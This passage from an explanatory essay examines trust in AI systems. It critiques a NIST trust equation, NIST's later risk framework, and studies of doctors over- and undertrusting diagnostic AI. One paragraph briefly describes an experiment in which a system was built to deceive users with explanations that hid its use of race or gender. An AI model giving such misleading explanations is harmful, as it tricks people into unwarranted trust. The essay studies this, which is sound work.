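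A deeper problem is that the formula has no place for a user's mistaken belief about how accurate the program is, even though perception is the idea the draft sets out to defend. Stanton and Jensen write that the user's perception of the available technical information is what contributes to trust, yet the values in their formula are measurements, made to standards that NIST was developing. The user's own judgment enters through the weights and the risk rating. The doctor at the start of this section hadn't heard that accuracy had risen to 95%, but 95% would still go into her equation.

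As a result, the equation can hardly represent overtrust. UTP and UX are at most 1 and risk is at least 1, so each can only lower T or leave it unchanged. T therefore never exceeds the weighted average of the measured values, however credulous the user or slick the interface. A user can trust too much only by giving those values the wrong weights. If an app scores 95% on reliability and 20% on privacy, and both matter equally, its proper average is 57.5%. A user who ignores privacy could reach a T of 0.95, but only at the lowest possible risk. At a risk of 2, that user's T could be no more than 0.475. The misplaced trust behind the grounding of the Royal Majesty would be very hard to describe with this equation.

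The simplest fix is to replace each measured value in the formula with the user's estimate of it. If a doctor believed that a 60% accurate program was 90% accurate, her equation would use 90%, and researchers could compare that with the measured 60%. The revised formula would also fit the draft's prose better.

Users do form false beliefs of this kind, sometimes because other people mislead them. VentureBeat (2021), a technology news site, discussed the draft alongside a 2019 experiment by the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who deliberately built an AI system to mislead people. The system used prohibited information such as race or gender, but its explanations mentioned only permitted features correlated with these, such as zip code. Users came to trust a system they should have rejected. In the draft's equation, however, explainability can only count in a system's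 favour. VentureBeat also described an IBM experiment in which people predicted a stranger's income with help from an AI. Showing them the AI's confidence level raised their trust but did not improve their decisions.

Adding up the nine characteristics causes a different problem, because strength in one makes up for failure in another. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating and her program scores zero on it, yet raising that score to 100% would lift the program's PTT only from 0.074 to 0.089. Some offsetting is realistic, since Mayer and colleagues thought people can trust someone who lacks one of the three qualities. But a doctor who must answer for a diagnosis might well refuse to use a program with no accountability, however secure it was. Unlike a weighted sum, a minimum score for each essential characteristic would account for this.

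Multiplying by UX has a related flaw. One of the draft's measures of usability is the quality of the task output, which depends partly on the system's accuracy. An inaccurate program may therefore score lower on both UX and PTT, although the equation treats them as independent. Stanton and Jensen say they don't yet know how the two are related, so the overlap is more a reason to do the research than an error.

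### Whose interests the system serves

None of the nine characteristics corresponds to benevolence in the 1995 model, or to purpose in Lee and See's. A system could be accurate, secure and explainable while working against the person using it. The Future of Life Institute proposed filling this gap with "loyalty", meaning how well a system serves someone's goals and interests. A diagnostic program loyal to the hospital might keep down the cost of care, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce her legal liability. The institute wanted the program to be loyal to the patient, as a human doctor has a duty to be. It also argued that users who suspect a system of serving somebody else will trust it less, whether or not they are right.

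Loyalty belongs on the list, but adding it to a weighted sum would have little effect. If the doctor rated loyalty 10 and her program scored zero on it, PTT would fall only from 0.074 to 0.064. Most patients would presumably think a program was more than slightly worse if it prioritized the hospital's budget over their health.

The equation leaves out the patient. Stanton and Jensen's abstract describes the user as "the human affected by the AI", but in their medical example the user is the doctor, and the diagnosis mainly affects the patient. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that choosing music for yourself differs from acting on behalf of others, and that some patients distrust their doctors whether or not the doctors trust the program. It suggested counting both people in User Trust Potential. A separate equation for the patient would be clearer, because a single number can't show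 that the doctor trusts the program and the patient doesn't.

In Real Life's *Standard Evasions*, Os Keyes, a doctoral student who studied technology and power, objected to the draft's whole framing, arguing that people never deal with an algorithm alone because its developers, marketers and owners have their own aims. When Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants, the participants worried less about whether Siri could answer a question than about what Apple and Amazon wanted. They expected the assistants to work well, which was part of the problem, because a system that works well is also good at extracting personal information. The draft's privacy characteristic covers some of this worry, but not a system that steers people towards the most profitable purchase.

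Keyes also complained that the draft ignores whether AI systems deserve trust. This is only partly fair, because Stanton and Jensen offered it as a complement to NIST's work on that question. Keyes is more persuasive about use. An employee whose company imposes tracking software on her has to use it, so her use isn't evidence that she trusts it. Stanton and Jensen write in their abstract that reliance on voice assistants implies that people find them trustworthy to some degree. Lee and See, whom the draft cites, distinguish trust from reliance, which gives good reason to doubt that inference.

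### NIST's later list

NIST soon published a different list of characteristics. It released its voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, about three weeks after it withdrew the draft. The guide's chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics:

- validity and reliability: the system does what its users need it to do, and keeps doing so
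- safety: it doesn't put people, property or the environment in danger
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system and hold someone responsible for it
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reaches a result and what the result means
- privacy: it respects people's control over their personal information
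- fairness: the people who build and run it keep harmful bias in check

The new list largely rearranges the old one. Accuracy now comes under validity and reliability, and security and resilience share an entry. The new list also drops objectivity and adds fairness, and neither list includes loyalty. Fairness and objectivity are not obviously the same, since Davis Wright Tremaine reports that objectivity can refer to using data that nobody has falsified or corrupted.

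The framework deals with managing risk and has no formula for a user's trust, so it doesn't replace the equation. But it combines the characteristics differently. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the rest, and describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Under that rule, the zero for accountability would weigh far more heavily against the doctor's program than it does in a sum. The student's music system has three zeros, but they might matter less, because NIST also says the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting.

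The 2023 list may change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). As of August 2026, the framework still carried a notice that a revision was in progress. The entry on fairness seems most likely to change, although the White House didn't name it.

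## Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust in the use of AI

A formula for trust leaves open how much trust would be a good thing. In their summary, Stanton and Jensen hope for wide "use and acceptance" of AI. They never discuss calibration in the body of the draft, although their reference list includes a guide to evaluating calibrated trust. Researchers who follow Lee and See want trust to match what a system can do, which sometimes means less of it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that designers of high-stakes systems should aim for calibration rather than "trust maximization". (Bashir is also co-author of the three-layer model of trust.)

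### Whether more trust would help

There is a good case for the draft's position, because people often reject advice that would have helped them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited, and could change their own answers. CORA searched guidelines and a textbook, and wrote its answers with Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in 2025.

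The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the doctor still rejected CORA's answer in 61 of 171 cases. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48. The two rates are almost identical, at about 36% and 35%, but CORA was usually right, so rejecting good advice cost far more answers than accepting bad advice. From the study's counts, one can work out how the doctors would have done if they had used CORA differently:

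| How the doctors answer | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| With CORA, as they actually used it | 608 | 82.6% |
| Always following CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Following CORA only when it is right and they are wrong | 692 | 94.0% |

Always following CORA would have beaten the doctors' own judgment by about five points, so more trust would have raised the average. But the doctors would also have given up all 48 of the correct answers that CORA contradicted, instead of 17. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which answers they lost, since missing a melanoma matters more than curing acne slowly. Nobody reaches the ideal in the last row, but it shows that doctors could gain more by telling good advice from bad than by trusting all of it.

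These figures probably make CORA look better than it is. The researchers used only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, which were less than half of the original set. They also had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors also gained little from GPT-4. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Undertrust could explain why the model helped doctors so little, but so could doctors asking it poor questions. Results for doctors using AI were better in later trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026),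 doctors in a 2026 trial did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they did not reliably beat the AI alone.

Greater trust in an AI system is safest where the system rarely fails. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists became less accurate in 32 readings, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake.

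Lee and See would not object to raising trust in such a system if pathologists were undertrusting it. The disagreement is about what to do when trust already exceeds capability, or when nobody has checked whether it does. To settle it for a given system, researchers would need to count both kinds of mistake in ordinary practice and weigh them by the harm they do. Few studies come close to doing this. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure, but average accuracy can rise while doctors abandon more of their correct answers.

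In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that calibration is too narrow a goal. They think it suits a person who supervises a machine and decides whether to accept its output. In less orderly work, neither side has all the information, and giving people more of it can tire them so much that they leave the decision to the machine. Chiou and Lee would rather study the person and machine as a pair, and ask whether the machine is *responsive*, meaning that it anticipates what people need and adapts usefully as the situation changes.

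For example, an ambulance dispatcher may know that her planning system is right 90% of the time, but that figure is of little use to her when a bridge closes. She needs the system to detect the closure, alert her, and help her change the plan.

Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that this view is hard to test until someone makes it measurable. Their team has reduced 15 known problems to five preliminary criteria and plans to test a scoring system with human participants. But responsiveness is better seen as adding to calibration than replacing it, because the dispatcher still has to decide whether the new plan is any good. One criterion also requires a machine to put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its user's own, and users would need to know that before relying on it. Researchers could show that the idea is useful by finding that responsiveness scores predict how well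 people and machines work together, even after accounting for accuracy and calibration.

### Whether trust ratings predict reliance

Both sides of that argument assume that changing people's trust changes what they do. Testing this requires separate measures of trust and reliance. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, though some record heart rate, sweating or eye movements. Scharowski and colleagues found that the questionnaire used most often has separate factors for trust and distrust. Researchers measure reliance by how often people switch a system on, hand it work or act on its advice.

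Studies of warning systems need two measures of behaviour. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, in this narrower sense, is carrying on as normal when it doesn't. A family may ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast, but still sleep soundly because it is silent. A single trust score would hide this difference. Counting how often people agree with an AI is also misleading, because a doctor who would have given the same answer anyway isn't relying on it. Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before showing them the AI's advice.

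The link between trust ratings and behaviour is weak. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations from studies that had measured both. The average was .15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in how much people depended on automation. Colquitt and colleagues found a much stronger link between trust and risk taking at work. The individual correlations in Patton's review ranged from −.23 to .71, and the highest came from only six operators in Muir and Moray's milk plant. Trust predicted how often people looked at the automation to check it somewhat better, with an average correlation of −.31 after Patton left out a study that hadn't tracked eye movements.

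Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation between the two. In the experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

A weak correlation need not mean that people are behaving badly. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time, and its user has no way of telling which answers are wrong. If she always follows it, she is right 80% of the time. If she "matches" its reliability by following it on a random 80% of questions and contradicting it on the rest, she is right only 68% of the time:

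0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A colleague who thinks the aid is right 95% of the time should also follow it every time. The two trust the aid to different degrees but should behave identically, so a study of such people would find no correlation between trust and reliance. For the same reason, calibrated trust doesn't mean relying on an aid in proportion to its reliability.

Self-confidence again mattered in Patton's own experiment with a simulated warehouse. People used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust affects dependence only when people clearly have a choice and something at risk. If they are right, laboratory tasks with little at stake will make trust look less important than it is.

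When an AI makes mistakes, people's trust ratings may change more than their reliance on it. Fike and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which trust ratings fell modestly after the AI made errors, and reliance fell even less. Fike and colleagues reviewed only six studies, and this was the only one with deliberate errors, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

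The largest recent survey suggests that trust matters more for how people use AI than for whether they use it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Although 54% were wary of trusting AI, 66% used it regularly. Employees' trust in AI at work barely predicted how often they used it (regression weight .05), whereas knowing how to use it was a much stronger predictor (.46). Employees who trusted AI more also tended to engage with it less critically (−.24), for example by checking its output less before using it.

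Two thirds of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 54% of the public were wary of AI. Because the two figures cover different populations, they can't show how many people distrust AI but still use its output unchecked. The negative weight suggests that wary employees are more careful on average, though it is small enough that there could be many exceptions.

The "two thirds" also appears to include people who had done this only rarely. Among students who use AI, the equivalent figure was 76%, but it falls to 49% without those who answered "rarely". Everyone in the survey was describing their own behaviour, so people who forget the answers they didn't check, or are embarrassed by them, will seem more careful than they are.

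Questionnaires can mislead in other ways. They often measure trust in a system as a whole, so they can't show whether someone trusts it on the right questions. Different questionnaires may also measure different things. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared trust scales and, according to the paper's title, found two constructs behind them. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers on calibrating trust and found that the way researchers had measured calibration often limited the conclusions they could support. None of the papers reported a field study.

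Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and choose what share of the work to give a robot, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the belt stops and players rate their trust in the robot and in themselves. This would supply the common unit missing from Lee and See, although the best share to give the robot may not equal its capability. A convincing test would follow the same people for months at their real jobs, ask how much they trust particular AI answers, and record whether they checked those answers and whether they were right.

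### Whether people can keep up with uneven and changing systems

Matching trust to capability is harder when a system's capability varies but its interface stays the same. Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with five language models on the same 2,207 questions. CORA answered 85.5% correctly with Google's Gemma 3 and 93.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5. On open-ended questions based on recent case reports, the figures were 60.2% and 80.5%. Because the question formats differ, the drop can't be attributed to harder cases alone, but a doctor who had learned to trust CORA on textbook questions would still need to trust it less on the case-report questions.

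People seem to get little help from an AI's answers in judging whether those answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, models released between 2022 and 2024. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

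The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers were a better guide to its accuracy than its output conveyed. These internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. Participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but someone used to easier questions would naturally guess too high. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half right. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

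Bad advice can mislead even experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

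Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But half the recommendations contained errors, which is a severe test, and the trial had no group working without AI. It therefore shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that they would have done better without AI.

Early accuracy can lead people to overtrust an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their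 accuracy still fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong.

The most obvious remedy is for the AI to express doubt when it has reason to. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these trials, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Expressing doubt might help more in everyday life, where people could look the question up or ask an expert.

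The method also depends on the model's stated confidence matching its actual chance of being right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are, and that their self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Developers can correct stated confidence using questions with known answers, but they would need to recheck the correction for each new model.

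Explanations often fail to help people judge when an AI is wrong. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. AI Consilium recounts a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received more information about how a system worked became worse at detecting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

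Citations look more promising because a reader can check them. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own. The table shows what happened when the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| What the doctor did | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
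| Kept her own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The doctors were right to pay attention to citations. In a subset of questions that three doctors had each rated, CORA was correct on 92.9% of those with a supporting citation and 65.8% of the rest. But the doctors were badly misled when CORA was wrong and a passage on the right disease or drug made its answer look well founded. The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the passages convincing because the answer had already persuaded them. To separate the effect of the citations from that of the answer, Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their subject.

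Training is not a reliable protection either. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course wasn't enough to protect them, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether it helped. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers controlled for how often they used it. The training may not be the cause, since people who choose to take a course may differ from those who don't.

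None of these experiments tested what happens when a familiar system gets a new version. The mammogram study comes closest because its simulated AI became less reliable after ten cases, but nobody told the radiologists which suggestions were wrong, so they had little chance to notice. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the model partway through several weeks of real use, telling only some users about the change, and giving only some users feedback on the model's mistakes. If Lee and See are right that trust lags behind performance, users would at first trust a better version too little and a worse one too much. Feedback should shorten the lag, but users might still not catch up before the next version arrives.
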